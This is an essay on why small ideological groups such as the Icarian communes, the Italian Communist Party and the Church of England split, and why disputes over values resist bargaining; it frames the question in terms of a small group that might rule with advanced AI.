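# Why small, ideologically committed groups split, and whether shared values would hold together a group controlling AI

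## What a split is, and which groups are in question

Revolutionary parties, religious sects and communes have a reputation for splitting. Their members agree with one another about far more than they do with outsiders, and many have given up careers, property or safety for the cause, but their quarrels often divide one organisation into two. Sociologists, psychologists, historians and political scientists have all studied these splits, usually under different names. Splits matter most when the group holds power over other people, who have to live with what the group does while it is united and with the consequences when it splits.

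The Icarians were French communists who followed Étienne Cabet, the author of a novel about a country without private property. About 260 of them landed at Nauvoo, Illinois, in March 1849, and by 1855 the colony had about five hundred members, with workshops, a school and a library. Shaw (1884), in *Icaria*, describes how the colony split. In December 1855 Cabet proposed to replace its elected board of six directors with a single president, who would serve four years and appoint and dismiss every other officer. The constitution allowed amendments only in March of every second year, so the proposal was out of order. Gallaher (1921), in *Icaria and the Icarians*, puts the opposition at 81 voters and Cabet's supporters at 54. The two parties ate at separate tables and spoke to each other only when work required it. In August 1856 the majority won control of the board, Cabet's party stopped working,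 and the new directors cut off its rations. The assembly expelled Cabet in October. About 180 people left for St Louis, where Cabet died within days of arriving.

Both sides in this dispute still believed in communism. Cabet's followers founded another Icarian commune outside St Louis. Many on the majority's side left when it decided to move to Iowa, but a remnant spent years there in log huts for the sake of the same doctrine. By 1863 only thirty-five men, women and children were left. Doctrine here means the stated beliefs that members must accept and that justify the group's decisions.

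### Schism, faction, purge and dissolution

A schism, or split, happens when part of a group leaves together and forms, or joins, a rival group. Lewis and Lewis, in *Sacred Schisms*, define the word similarly and allow its use outside religion. In psychology, Hart and Van Vugt (2006), in *From Fault Line to Group Fission*, use "fission" to mean two or more members leaving together to start a new group or join an existing one. They note that other researchers call the same event a schism, a faction, a group exit or a breakaway. This loose usage is a problem because some of these words fit quite different events.

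A faction is an organised subgroup that competes for control of a group while still belonging to it. Cabet's party was a faction for most of 1856. A faction does not always end in a schism. Twenty years later, the Icarians in Iowa again had two parties. In February 1877 the parties divided the offices between them and chose a president who had sided with neither, and the peace lasted some months.

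To count as a split, a departure must also produce a rival group. Early in 1849, before the colony reached Nauvoo, about 200 of the 480 Icarians then in New Orleans withdrew, taking $5,000 of the common money. Most sailed home to France and took no further part in utopian projects. The movement lost two-fifths of its people in a few weeks, but this was a mass exit rather than a schism because those who left did not form a rival group.

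A group dissolves, rather than splits, when it ends without a successor. New Icaria, the last of the Iowa communes, voted unanimously to disband in 1895, when most of its members were old, and a court closed the accounts three years later. *Life in New Icaria, Iowa* (Blick and Grant) quotes the economist Charles Gide's verdict that it died "neither of poverty nor strife, but simply of old age." Anyone who counts every failed commune as evidence of quarrelling will overstate how often communes split. *The Icarians in Iowa* (Sargent, 1972) lists seven Icarian communities, which lasted from three months to twenty years. All seven ended, but the shortest-lived, in Texas, failed because the land was bad, and the longest-lived, New Icaria, closed by agreement.

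A purge, the removal of members by those who keep control, produces the opposite error. The assembly's vote to expel Cabet was unanimous, so the fifty-odd voters on his side must have stopped attending. A visitor to the commune that winter would have found no opposition. A party that expels its dissenters also looks united afterwards, and nobody can tell from its votes or public statements at one moment whether that unity required an expulsion.

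The events of 1856 were both a purge and a schism, and such overlaps are common. In *Schism*, Ammerman (1987) sorts religious schisms by which side thinks the other has strayed. Sometimes the parent body condemns a reformer who had no wish to leave, as the Massachusetts Bay Colony did with the Puritan dissidents Anne Hutchinson and Roger Williams, and the exiles then start their own group. Sometimes those leaving condemn the parent while it tries to keep them, as when many Filipino congregations left the Roman Catholic hierarchy in 1902. Most often, Ammerman judges, each side condemns the other. Ammerman adds that people have often fully separated in their minds before the organisation divides, which fits what happened at the dining tables in Nauvoo.

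Cohesion is a group's ability to keep acting together without a schism, a purge or dissolution. Members of a cohesive group need not agree or even like each other. Cohesion is not good in itself, since a cohesive group can pursue terrible goals.

### Three kinds of committed group

A vanguard party is a revolutionary party that recruits a committed minority to lead a much larger class, whereas an ordinary party would enrol any sympathiser. Lenin set out the model in the pamphlet *What Is to Be Done?* (1902). He argued that workers left to themselves would fight only for better wages, so socialism needed a disciplined organisation of full-time revolutionaries who had mastered the theory. Members may argue before a decision is made but must carry it out afterwards. The party bases its claim to lead on having the right analysis of society, so a dispute about the analysis is also a dispute about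 who should be in charge. Lenin's Bolsheviks began as one side of a split in the Russian Social Democratic Labour Party in 1903 and took power in 1917, though most of the parties that imitated them never came close to doing so.

Sociologists use "sect", an insult in ordinary speech, to mean a small religious body that asks more of its members than the established churches do and keeps some distance from the society around it. H. Richard Niebuhr, whose 1929 book on American denominations Ammerman summarises, argued that sects arise when poorer believers want a religion that meets their needs, with more emotion, stricter ethics and a stronger expectation of a new age than well-off churchgoers want. For Niebuhr, a sect began by splitting from a church. Its founders left on principle, and their successors grow up with that example.

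In a utopian community, or commune, members live together, pool some or all of their property, and try to build a small version of the society they want for everyone. Nearly two thousand French people passed through the Icarian colonies in half a century, though never many more than five hundred at a time. Blick and Grant consider the colonies' troubles typical of American communes: quarrels over political authority, tension between the individual and the collective, and better prospects outside. The exit cost, meaning what a member loses by leaving, is also higher in a commune than in a party. The member gives up a home and a job together, and the constitution at Nauvoo returned only half of the property the person had brought in.

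### Values and interests

All three belong towards the value-driven end of a scale that runs from value-driven to interest-driven groups. People join and stay in a value-driven group mainly to bring about a state of the world they think right, and in an interest-driven group mainly to get money, office, safety or status for themselves. A commune of volunteers living on corn bread and bacon is near the value-driven end, while a clique of officers who seize a treasury is near the interest-driven end.

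Both definitions include the word "mainly" because most groups, and most people, mix the two motives. The second Icarian schism is an example. In the 1870s the younger members in Iowa, some of them veterans of the Paris Commune of 1871, wanted more propaganda, more recruits and votes for women. These were matters of principle, but Shaw points out that women's votes would also have given the younger members a majority in the assembly. They had sound communist grounds for attacking three households that kept private garden plots, but they also proposed that the commune sell the grapes.

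When the assembly voted nineteen to thirteen against dividing the estate, the young party could have resigned and started again, as hundreds of Icarians had before. But they would have had to leave most of the property behind, and the commune's assets came to about $60,000. The majority could not expel them, because expulsion required a two-thirds vote. So the minority went to court and argued, among other things, that their elders had broken the commune's charter as an agricultural society by practising communism. In August 1878 the court declared the charter forfeit. Arbitrators divided the land, and each side set up a commune on its share.

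It is hard to say whether the Icarians were fighting for communism or for land, because they wanted the land in order to practise communism on it. Roughly, a group is driven more by values if most members would leave once it abandoned its cause, and more by rewards if most would leave once the rewards ran out. The Icarians count as value-driven on this test, since their rewards had been poor for decades. Many ruling parties would be harder to classify.

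### When the small group rules

The group whose cohesion matters most to everyone else is the winning coalition, which *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues, 2003) defines as the people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power. They belong to the selectorate, the larger pool of everyone with some chance of joining the coalition. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate and the winning coalition is roughly the voters needed to win. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, all adults could vote, but the coalition was the Republican Guard and Hussein's kinsmen.

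*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (2001), an earlier article by Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, explains the mechanism. A ruler can spend on public goods that reach everyone, such as courts and schools, or on private goods that reach only supporters, such as contracts and immunity from the law. A ruler who needs ten supporters can make them all rich, but one who needs ten million can't, and does better by spending on public goods.

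Loyalty also depends on how many people are eligible for a place in the coalition. A supporter who defects to a challenger may be passed over once the challenger is in power. If the challenger fills W places from a selectorate of S equally eligible people, the defector's chance of a place is about W/S. With ten places, that chance is one in two if there are twenty candidates, but one in a thousand if there are ten thousand, which makes defection look foolish. Small coalitions are therefore loyal when their members are easy to replace and much less loyal when they are not, which is why the theory predicts weak loyalty in monarchies and military juntas.

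The theory assumes that coalition members follow their interests and stay as long as the ruler's offer is better than the challenger's. It has also been criticized on other grounds. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions how useful the two concepts are in autocracies that have no working rules for changing leaders. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the book's statistics suffer from omitted variable bias, which means attributing to one factor the effect of another that the analysis leaves out. Neither objection undermines the basic idea that some set of people could bring a ruler down by withdrawing their support, even where nobody can say exactly who they are.

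The coalition's cohesion can harm or protect the people outside it. While it holds, the ruler can govern badly and keep the job, because the few who could remove the ruler are doing well. Dictatorships have committed nearly 85 per cent of mass killings by governments since the fall of the Berlin Wall, according to Geddes, Wright and Frantz in *How Dictatorships Work*. When the coalition breaks, outsiders may get relief, or they may get a civil war. Svolik, a political scientist who studies dictatorships, therefore separates the conflict between rulers and the masses from the conflict between a dictator and the elites who share power.

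Broad support seems to help with the masses more than with the elites. Kiflemariam and Knutsen (2026), in *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival*, summarise data on regimes from 1789 to 2020. An otherwise average regime that rests on a single social group has about a 10 per cent chance of breaking down in the following year, against less than 4 per cent for one that rests on ten or more. The number of supporters matters as well, but only for some dangers. Larger coalitions went with fewer breakdowns through popular uprising and with no clear reduction in military coups or in self-coups, where a sitting leader seizes extra power. (These coalitions include broad social groups, so they are wider than a winning coalition in the strict sense.)

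Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, which has limited how small a ruling coalition can be. Advanced AI might do enough of the work these people do to let a very small group rule without them. Would such a group stay united longer if it were held together by shared values or by money and office?

### What the record leaves out

Much of what is known about the Icarian quarrels comes from the participants. In 1856 both sides published many memorials, resolutions and pamphlets, and Shaw collected a large number of them. The dispute of the 1870s produced a lawsuit, letters to the local newspaper and a two-part pamphlet by the president of the commune. Sargent found that most accounts of the Iowa colonies either took a side or were written before the events were over.

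New Icaria, meanwhile, lived in peace for nearly twenty years, and Blick and Grant found that historians had written little about the Icarians after 1878. Even the commune's own newspaper seldom mentioned its affairs. One issue from 1885 does describe daily life, including the vegetable soup served at breakfast, but Blick and Grant suspect the editor printed the description to fill space.

This is a selection problem, and it can be large. Suppose that 20 of 100 sects split, and that historians write about nine in ten of the sects that split but only two in ten of the others. They will then have covered 18 sects that split and 16 that stayed together. Someone who read all of their work would conclude that more than half of all sects split, when the true figure is one in five.

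Vivid cases can still show how a split unfolds and what it is about. To estimate how often groups split, researchers have to list every group of a given kind, including the uneventful ones, and count the splits. They have done this for very few populations, American denominations among them. Tallies such as the number of rival Trotskyist internationals are no substitute. Relying on vivid cases can also miss splits in groups not known for quarrelling, such as firms, which rarely publicise them. Hart and Van Vugt cite a North American survey which estimated that one in five businesses began as a breakaway from a parent organisation.

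## How a disagreement over doctrine becomes a split

Most disagreements over doctrine do not cause a split. In the mid-1960s the Italian Communist Party (PCI) had a right wing around Giorgio Amendola and a left wing around Pietro Ingrao, and two decades later it had a group of reformists who wanted an alliance with the Socialists. Officially the party had no such "currents", and the word itself was taboo. The party survived all of these disagreements. But when its leader proposed giving up the communist name in 1989, members argued for fifteen months and then split into two parties.

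The social psychologists Fabio Sani and Stephen Reicher have tried to explain why some disputes end in a split when most do not. They had little earlier research to build on. According to *Why groups fall apart* (2012), a chapter on their model, psychologists had mostly studied how people conform to a majority, obey an authority, or overlook alternatives because they want to be unanimous.

### From a proposed change to an intention to leave

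In *Contested identities and schisms in groups* (2000), Sani and Reicher start from self-categorization theory, which holds that people who see themselves as members of the same group expect to agree about what matters to it, and argue until they do. They infer that members who find they cannot agree have a reason to suspect that they are not one group. Committed people may react so strongly to differences that look small from outside because they had expected more agreement.

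A split begins when a group adopts, or is about to adopt, a new belief, rule or ritual, and members disagree about whether this new norm touches something central. Sani explains what "central" means in *Identity groups, perceived group continuity, and schism* (2025), a commentary on Moffett's *What is a Society* (2025). Members know that their group has changed over the years, but they believe its core stays the same, and they see its history as one connected story. They can put up with a new norm they dislike if it fits that story, but find it much harder to accept one that seems to contradict it. How large the change would look to an outsider matters less. Moffett, a biologist, remarks in reply that George Washington would find today's United States a foreign place.

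Members who see a break with the core may conclude that the group has lost its identity, a belief that Sani and a colleague, John Todman, named "identity subversion". This is stronger than believing that the group has made a mistake, which members can campaign to reverse at the next party congress. Members who think the party has lost its identity may feel there is no party left to campaign in.

The group then stops looking like a single unit and starts to look like a collection of people, which psychologists call a loss of "entitativity". The Icarians who ate at separate tables in Nauvoo had probably reached this point. The dissenters also come to feel that they cannot make their objections heard. Both perceptions make them more inclined to leave.

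Sani and Todman (2002), in *Should we stay or should we go?*, tested the whole sequence on 211 Church of England officials who opposed the ordination of women as priests. The data fitted the predicted model. In that model, officials who thought that women priests changed something fundamental were more likely to believe that the church had lost its identity. Those who believed this tended also to feel unheard and to see the church as no longer one body, and these perceptions made them more inclined to leave.

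In the version of the model that Sani published in 2005, members who think the group has changed beyond recognition stop identifying with it. A breakaway group then attracts them because it seems to have kept the values that the parent group lost, and joining it preserves their sense of belonging to something continuous.

### The Italian Communist Party, 1989–1991

At its peak in 1976, the Italian Communist Party won 12 million votes, 34 per cent of the total. On 12 November 1989, three days after the fall of the Berlin Wall, its secretary, Achille Occhetto, told a gathering in Bologna that the party could no longer follow old paths. *Mourning the demise of the Italian Communist Party* (Chabert, 2023) reports that many activists, and even some party leaders, learned from that evening's news that the party's name would change. It adds that the central committee approved the proposal within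 weeks but, faced with widespread discontent, called a special congress to vote on three motions.

Occhetto's motion, to create a new political organisation, won 65.8 per cent at the congress of March 1990. A second motion, which accepted the need for change but opposed dissolving the party, took 30.8 per cent. A third, which rejected any "liquidation" and called for a return to anti-capitalism, took 3.4 per cent. Some supporters of the losing motions joined forces, but Occhetto won again by about the same margin at the final congress in February 1991. The majority founded the Democratic Party of the Left (PDS), which joined the Socialist International. On the last day of the congress, a group of delegates announced a movement that became the Communist Refoundation Party (PRC).

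Sani and Reicher (1998) interviewed 26 members of the two parties that succeeded the Italian Communist Party (PCI) and analysed their arguments in *When consensus fails*. The interviewees disagreed about what the PCI had been, but in every argument they presented their own side as true to the party's real identity and the other side as contradicting it. This included the members who had just abolished the party, along with its name and symbol.

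The same claims come up in Chabert's 2019 and 2020 interviews with 19 former local leaders in Turin. Gaspare Enrico, who supported the change, argued that the PCI had already been more moderate than the German Social Democrats on several issues, so the new party only admitted what was already true. Others traced the change back to Enrico Berlinguer, the party's best-loved secretary, who had distanced it from Moscow years earlier. On the other side, Maria Grazia Sestero called Occhetto's announcement "insanity, a liquidation, even a form of treason." Delfo Rafaschieri still thinks that the majority gave up the party's identity to get into government.

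Rafaschieri accuses the other side of swapping its values for office, and Chabert's evidence gives the charge slight support. Age, class and gender did not predict which side the Turin leaders took, but the higher they had risen in the party, the more likely they were to back Occhetto. Paid officials were especially likely to back him, and Chabert suggests that their bond with the party apparatus was partly material. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from 19 informants who were not chosen at random. Still, a member's view of what is essential to a group may depend partly on their position in it.

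### The Church of England and the ordination of women

The Church of England began ordaining women as deacons, its lowest clerical rank, in 1987. In 1992 its governing body, the General Synod, voted to admit them to the priesthood as well, and some clergy left their posts in protest (Fry, 2021, *Clergy, capital, and gender inequality*). The first women became priests in 1994.

For their 2000 paper, Sani and Reicher analysed a video and a booklet that Forward in Faith, an organisation opposed to women priests, had produced for a rally. The organisation argued that women priests would turn the Church of England into a sect by cutting it off from the rest of the Christian world, and that they would change its doctrine. In its view, either change threatened the church's existence and so called for all-out opposition.

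Supporters of women priests denied that the reform had changed anything essential. Sani's commentary on Moffett, which draws on two longitudinal studies of the dispute (Sani and Reicher 1999), reports their reasoning. They said the reform made explicit a value that had always been implicit in the church, the equality of men and women before God, and they believed this made the church truer to itself.

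The two sides in the dispute over women's ordination could both believe in equality and still disagree about whether it applied to the priesthood. Women Against the Ordination of Women, a campaign group that Heaton describes in *Christian feminism?*, favoured women's equality but objected to imposing secular values on sacramental matters. There was also no obvious compromise, since a woman is either a priest or not.

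Refusing a change can produce the same sense of betrayal as making one. *What lies beneath the Church's conflicts* (Prysor-Jones, 2026) compares the events of 1992 with the current argument over blessings for same-sex couples. The church has held back separate services of blessing for now because the consequences would be too serious. Many who wanted the services see this as a failure by the church's chief pastors, while others see the prospect of having them as a moral injury.

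### Does it help to give dissenters a hearing?

Even if Forward in Faith's members all accepted its diagnosis, they did not all have to leave the church. According to the 2000 paper, opponents fought on inside the church if they expected a chance to advance their position there, and broke away if they did not. The church made room for them by introducing the idea of "two integrities", which, as Fry explains, accommodates both those who affirm women's ordination and those who hold traditional views.

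The two papers treat voice differently, and the difference matters to any leader who wants to prevent a split. In the 2000 paper, two people who are equally sure that the church has betrayed itself may act differently, one staying because they expect a hearing and the other leaving because they don't. A leader who offers a hearing can therefore keep both. In the 2002 model, people feel unheard partly because they believe that the church has lost its identity. Offering them a hearing may then come too late, because people who think the real church has gone may not care about a seat on its committees.

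Evidence from elsewhere is mixed on whether communication and access to decision-making prevent splits. The dissertation *Why Do Rebels Split?* argues that factions emerge in centralised rebel groups when leaders block junior cadres from senior decision-making bodies, which suggests that access would have helped. But in *A Model of Group Sundering*, Clements (2003) found that communication made participants who agreed with the group's beliefs more likely to stay and those who disagreed more likely to leave.

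The Italian communists debated the change at length. They held two congresses and several central committee meetings, and opponents once filled a three-thousand-seat theatre in Turin. Giancarlo Quagliotti, who voted with the majority, told Chabert that the long debate was an error because it "drove everyone's positions apart instead of reconciling them". The opponents could speak as much as they liked, but they lost by about two to one each time. Dissenters probably want some prospect of changing the outcome, and a chance to speak without that prospect may only confirm that they are outnumbered.

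### Commitment to the goal and commitment to the group

In the doctoral thesis *Leave or Remain?*, Mazzuca points out that the model doesn't explain why the same cause may lead one member to leave and another to stay. Mazzuca looked to emotion for an explanation. In two studies around the Brexit referendum, people who perceived a moral threat felt more moral outrage, which was associated with a stronger intention to leave the European Union. A third study separated outrage into anger and contempt and found that contempt, rather than anger, raised people's willingness to leave, because it led them to disengage from the group. One possible explanation is that angry members still want the others to behave better, while contemptuous members have given up on them.

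In *A Motivational Analysis of Group Schisms*, a University of Maryland dissertation, Dugas (2017) looks instead at what members are committed to. They may be committed to the goal, such as an independent state or the end of private property, or to the group itself. Psychologists measure commitment to the group as identification, the sense of being part of a "we". People strongly committed to either will work hard and turn up to meetings, so in ordinary times it is hard to tell them apart.

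Commitment to the goal and commitment to the group conflict when another organisation seems to serve the goal better. Someone committed to the goal sees the organisation as a means and will leave it for one that works better, whereas someone committed to the group values membership for its own sake and loses something by leaving, even if the goal would benefit.

Dugas ran six studies, three of them pilots. In all three pilots, people who were more committed to a goal were more supportive of leaving a moderate group for a more extreme splinter group. In Study 1, commitment to the goal increased the desire to split off and use more extreme means, while identification with the parent group independently reduced it. In Study 2, commitment to the goal was less strongly linked to support for a split when the parent group seemed open to compromise. In Study 3, the effects of commitment to the goal,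 identification with the parent group and the splinter group's apparent effectiveness each depended on the other two.

The evidence that commitment to the goal makes people more willing to split is stronger than the evidence that commitment to the group holds them back. The three pilots and Study 1 support the first claim, and Study 2 adds a condition to it. The second claim rests mainly on Study 1, and Study 3 complicates it because the effect of identifying with the group varied with the circumstances.

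If Dugas is right, members who joined a value-driven group for its cause have a reason to leave whenever another organisation seems more likely to advance it. A leader who tests recruits for devotion to the cause may therefore learn little about whether they would stay through a serious disagreement over how to serve it.

Attachment to the group does not always keep members from leaving, though. *A theoretical framework for polarization* argues that the members who drive fragmentation are likely to be those who identify strongly with the parent camp. Whether this contradicts Study 1 depends largely on what members think they are attached to. Luciano Casadei, one of the Turin leaders, had voted for the second motion and was furious at Occhetto's announcement, but he joined the PDS because "for me, it was still the Party." Sestero joined the breakaway PRC out of a sense of coherence and in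 sympathy with members who felt betrayed. Both were attached to the PCI but disagreed about which of its successors deserved that attachment. Identification with a group probably keeps people in it as long as they believe it is still the group they joined, but may contribute to their leaving once they stop believing that.

Dugas's studies also cover only departures from a moderate parent group to an extreme splinter group. Dugas chose these because many people consider splinter groups more violent and extreme than their parents. Robinson and Crenshaw (2023), in *Splinter groups less violent than parent organizations*, found the reverse among militant groups, at least for violence. The Italian cases fit Dugas's picture better. *One root, different branches* recounts that after the neo-fascist Movimento Sociale Italiano dissolved itself in 1995, most members joined its more moderate successor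 and a minority founded two more extreme parties. But in both Italian splits the minority could say that it was keeping to the old line. Members who seem to have moved to the extreme may have only refused to move with the majority, and they need not have been drawn to extreme means.

### Testing the model

Sani and Reicher interviewed the Italian communists after the split, when each of them already belonged to one of the successor parties. They therefore had reason to defend the side they had chosen, whether by accusing the old party of betraying itself or by claiming to have kept its spirit. Forward in Faith made its video and booklet to rally supporters. The interviews and the Forward in Faith materials are good evidence of how people justify a split, but weaker evidence that a sense of betrayal caused it, since members might choose a side out of friendship or ambition and find the argument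 about identity afterwards.

Something like this may have happened when the Irish republican movement split. According to a summary by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, John Morrison studied how rank-and-file members chose sides, and he challenges the natural assumption that people who risk their lives for a cause choose by ideology.

The survey of 211 church officials gets closer to the process, but all of the officials already opposed women priests. It can help explain why some opponents were more inclined to leave than others, but not why people became opponents. It also doesn't show the order of events. An official who had already decided to leave for some other reason might then begin to see the church as divided and unwilling to listen to objections, and would give much the same answers. The longitudinal studies of 1999 are better suited to this problem because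 they followed the dispute over time.

The survey and Mazzuca's studies measured intentions to leave, and Dugas measured support for a split, so none of them shows whether people actually left. Wagoner, Barreto and Rinella (2019), in *When "we" leave "them"*, add that earlier researchers mostly asked about each person's own intention to leave. Wagoner and colleagues ask whether a schism involves both breaking away from the parent group and forming a new one, which a question about individual exit cannot settle. It is similarly unclear whether the Church of England departures were a schism. Many of those who left joined another church, but if they left one at a time, these were individual resignations.

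Members who oppose a change in their party do not always leave, as the Turin communists show. Of Chabert's 19 informants, thirteen joined the PDS, three joined the PRC, one helped to found a party with no communist roots, and two joined no party. Across Italy, about two-thirds of the party's members ended up in the PDS. Among the informants who had opposed the change, some stayed with the majority, some broke away and some gave up party membership. Sestero left the PRC as well, in 1995, because it had become "a bit sectarian, a bit authoritarian." A survey of members' intentions in 1990 would have had trouble predicting these choices.

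Sani and Reicher also chose two disputes already famous for dividing people, so their studies cannot show how often members feel betrayed and the group holds together anyway. Little other research fills this gap, and *A lived experience theory of schism (LETS)* (2022) calls research on schism "surprisingly scant". Both disputes also took place in very large organisations. A commune of five hundred people or a committee of ten might follow the same steps much faster or skip some, but these studies cannot show whether that happens.

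A group may split even if its members don't feel it has lost its identity. Bliuc, Hamilton and Muntele (2024), in *Diversity, dissent, and fragmentation in the #MeToo movement*, propose that groups can fragment when members agree on their identity and goals but differ over how to achieve those goals. They surveyed 363 people in Australia and 135 in Romania, and found that the motives and emotions that predicted support for changing society differed from those that predicted support for punishing offenders. This difference could plausibly divide a group, but the surveys measured which actions people endorsed, and nobody in the study had left a group.

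Other researchers have studied actual departures. Hart and Van Vugt studied group fission in laboratory experiments, where they could watch people leave. In *The politics of fission*, Ceron (2015) assembled a dataset of the strength and policy positions of factions in Italian parties between 1946 and 2011 to study which ones broke away. Ceron treats a breakaway as the result of bargaining between a party's leaders and a minority faction. This raises the question of what the leaders could have offered the faction to make it stay, which the psychological model does not cover.

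## Why disputes over values are hard to settle by bargaining

Party leaders who want to keep a dissatisfied faction can usually offer it something, such as committee seats or a larger share of the budget. These offers work well when the faction wants more of something the leaders can divide, but badly when the faction wants the party to stay communist and the leaders want it to abandon communism.

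In his 1994 essay *Social Conflicts as Pillars of Democratic Market Society*, the economist Albert Hirschman asked why some conflicts bind a society together while others tear it apart. According to *A Self-Subversive Temperament*, a profile of Hirschman (Ferraton and Frobert, 2014), he distinguished divisible conflicts from indivisible, "either-or" ones. In his view, most disputes in a market democracy are divisible "conflicts over getting more or less", such as how much of the national income each region or industry receives. The parties can meet somewhere in the middle, and they get practice at compromise because the same disputes keep coming back. He associated indivisible conflicts with societies split by ethnicity, language or religion.

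Hirschman was writing about whole countries, but his distinction also suggests why a small group with a doctrine might find its quarrels hard to settle. Two wings of a trade union that disagree over a wage claim can choose a figure between their two proposals. It is harder to see what compromise the Church of England could have offered people who believed that a woman could not be a priest.

### Side payments

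A side payment is something, not necessarily money, that the winners of a decision give the losers to get them to accept it. Under the Camp David Accord, Israel gave the Sinai back to Egypt in return for concessions that included diplomatic recognition. Young (1994), in *Dividing the Indivisible*, cites this as a case of adding more goods to the negotiation until both sides can agree.

Side payments work because people value things differently. If the winners gain more from a decision than the losers lose, the winners can compensate the losers and still be better off. Money suits this because it is easy to divide into small amounts and nearly everyone wants it.

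Suppose five members of a group split 100 units of money equally, at 20 each. The two who do most of the work then demand 30 each. The others object, and the group settles on 26 for each of those two and 16 for each of the other three. It could have settled on any amount between 20 and 30 for each of the two.

Money can also settle disputes that aren't about money. Suppose the group is thinking of moving to another city. Three members value the move at 15 units each, and the other two would each be 10 units worse off. In a plain vote, the two lose. But if each of the three pays 10 units, the two can receive 15 each, and everyone ends up 5 units better off than if the group had stayed.

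Disputes over money can also be unstable. Suppose five members divide 100 units by majority rule. Three of them could vote themselves 33 units each and leave the other two with half a unit each. Those two could then offer one of the three 40 units and keep 30 each. Some majority can always replace one division with another, so a stable ruling coalition needs more than a divisible prize. But the losers of each round have a reason to stay, because they can propose a new division in the next one.

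### The same five choose a doctrine

The five must now choose between two doctrines, Red and Blue. Three members support Red and two support Blue. Each member values life under their own doctrine at 1 and life under the other at 0.

If they vote, Red wins, and its three supporters get 1 each while the two Blues get nothing. The Blues may accept this if they expect to win on other questions. Voting fails when the same people lose every time on the question they care about most, as Occhetto's opponents did at two congresses in a row.

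The group could instead draw a member's name at random and adopt that member's doctrine. Red then has a three-in-five chance and Blue a two-in-five chance, so each Red supporter gets 0.6 on average and each Blue supporter 0.4. Theorists call this rule random dictatorship. According to *Exploring Welfare Maximization and Fairness in Participatory Budgeting* (2024), two standards of fairness towards groups of voters both reduce to random dictatorship when every voter strictly ranks the options. This fairness comes with a lower expected total for the five members, 2.6 compared with 3 under the vote.

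The lottery's main weakness is that it leaves at least two people with nothing. They may demand another draw, or object that chance cannot make a false doctrine true. Young finds that societies seldom use lotteries when the stakes are high, and attributes this to people's dislike of risk and to the envy and regret that follow a draw. At the partition of India in 1947, an aide to the viceroy tossed a coin for two sets of ceremonial carriages, and India won the gold ones. Pakistan's representative was already so angry that the aide did not risk a second toss for the remaining item, a coachman's horn, and kept it himself.

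Taking turns avoids the gamble. Red could govern for three years in every five and Blue for two, which gives the same averages of 0.6 and 0.4. The four powers that occupied Vienna after the Second World War similarly rotated the chairmanship of the council that ran the city centre. But taking turns depends on each side handing over power when its turn ends, and the side in office may have used its turn to make its power permanent. It also fails when a decision is hard to reverse. A church cannot easily ordain women for three years and then treat them as laywomen for two, and a party that has dissolved itself may have no members left to revive it.

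Finally, the group could put 60 of its 100 units into Red's programme and 40 into Blue's. If three-fifths of a programme is worth three-fifths as much as the whole, the members again get 0.6 and 0.4. The three methods give the same numbers because they have the same mathematical form. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) define a "mixture" of outcomes, which can be read as a lottery, shares of time or shares of a budget. They propose that each of *n* members should get an outcome they like at least 1/*n* of the time, and that a group of like-minded members should get one in proportion to its size. For the two Blues, the second standard means two-fifths of the time, which all three mixtures give them, whereas the vote gives them nothing.

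Aziz and colleagues are concerned with frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as when a chess club should meet. They write that for rare, high-stakes decisions, choosing a single outcome is best and a lottery is only second best. A revolutionary party's choice of doctrine is much closer to a rare, high-stakes decision.

Dividing the budget can also waste it. Fennell (2020), in an essay on environmental law, calls a good indivisible if it is very costly to divide or worth much less in parts, and gives bridges and pipelines as examples. Suppose each doctrine's programme needs at least 70 units to achieve anything. With a 60–40 split, neither programme works, and all five members get 0. A vote or a lottery would at least have paid for one working programme.

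*Fair Lotteries for Participatory Budgeting* (2024) shows, though, that a lottery cannot always replace a division. With 100 units, the group could pay for five-sevenths of each of two 70-unit programmes. But giving each complete programme a five-in-seven chance would sometimes mean funding both, at a cost of 140 units. With 200 units, the group could fund both, which is one reason the amount to be shared matters in any plan to divide future resources among rival values.

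The 60–40 split also works only if neither programme undoes the other and members are content with a partial victory. If Blue's supporters spend their 40 units campaigning against Red, Red's supporters will spend part of their money answering them. And someone who believes, as Forward in Faith's members did, that the other side's practice destroys the group's identity may put no value on a group that follows that practice two-fifths of the time.

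The two Blues might do best by taking 40 units and leaving. Each side would then live under its own doctrine, and all five members would get 1 if they cared only about their own group's doctrine. This would be a schism, roughly like the one in 1878, when the Icarians' arbitrators divided the land between two communes. Dividing resources between doctrines can therefore split a group if it goes too far.

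A side payment might also settle the choice of doctrine, even though a doctrine cannot be divided. If each Blue supporter would accept Red's doctrine for 15 units, the Reds could pay 10 each, as they did over the move to another city. But the values of 1 and 0 do not show whether the Blues would accept any such payment.

### Offering money for sacred values

Psychologists use the term "sacred values" for values that people refuse to trade for money or other material benefits. Earlier laboratory experiments, mostly with North American students and made-up scenarios, found that proposals to make such trades outrage people. But participants changed their minds easily enough that some researchers called these values "pseudosacred", meaning that people would compromise if offered enough.

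*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises they were asked about. Some merely had a strong preference, while others, whom the researchers called moral absolutists, would refuse a trade however much it benefited their people. The absolutists made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and roughly 80 per cent of the refugees.

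Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, assigned at random. The basic version asked for a painful compromise in exchange for peace. Another version added a material benefit. In the remaining version, the other side gave up something sacred of its own, in a way that the researchers designed to change nothing practical. Three of the six deals were as follows:

| Who read it | The compromise | Added material benefit | Added symbolic concession |
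|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99 per cent of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
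| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

Participants who merely had a strong preference opposed the deal less when it came with money. But adding a benefit made the absolutists angrier and more disgusted, and increased their support for violent opposition. Some deals offered money, while others promised a life free of war and terrorism.

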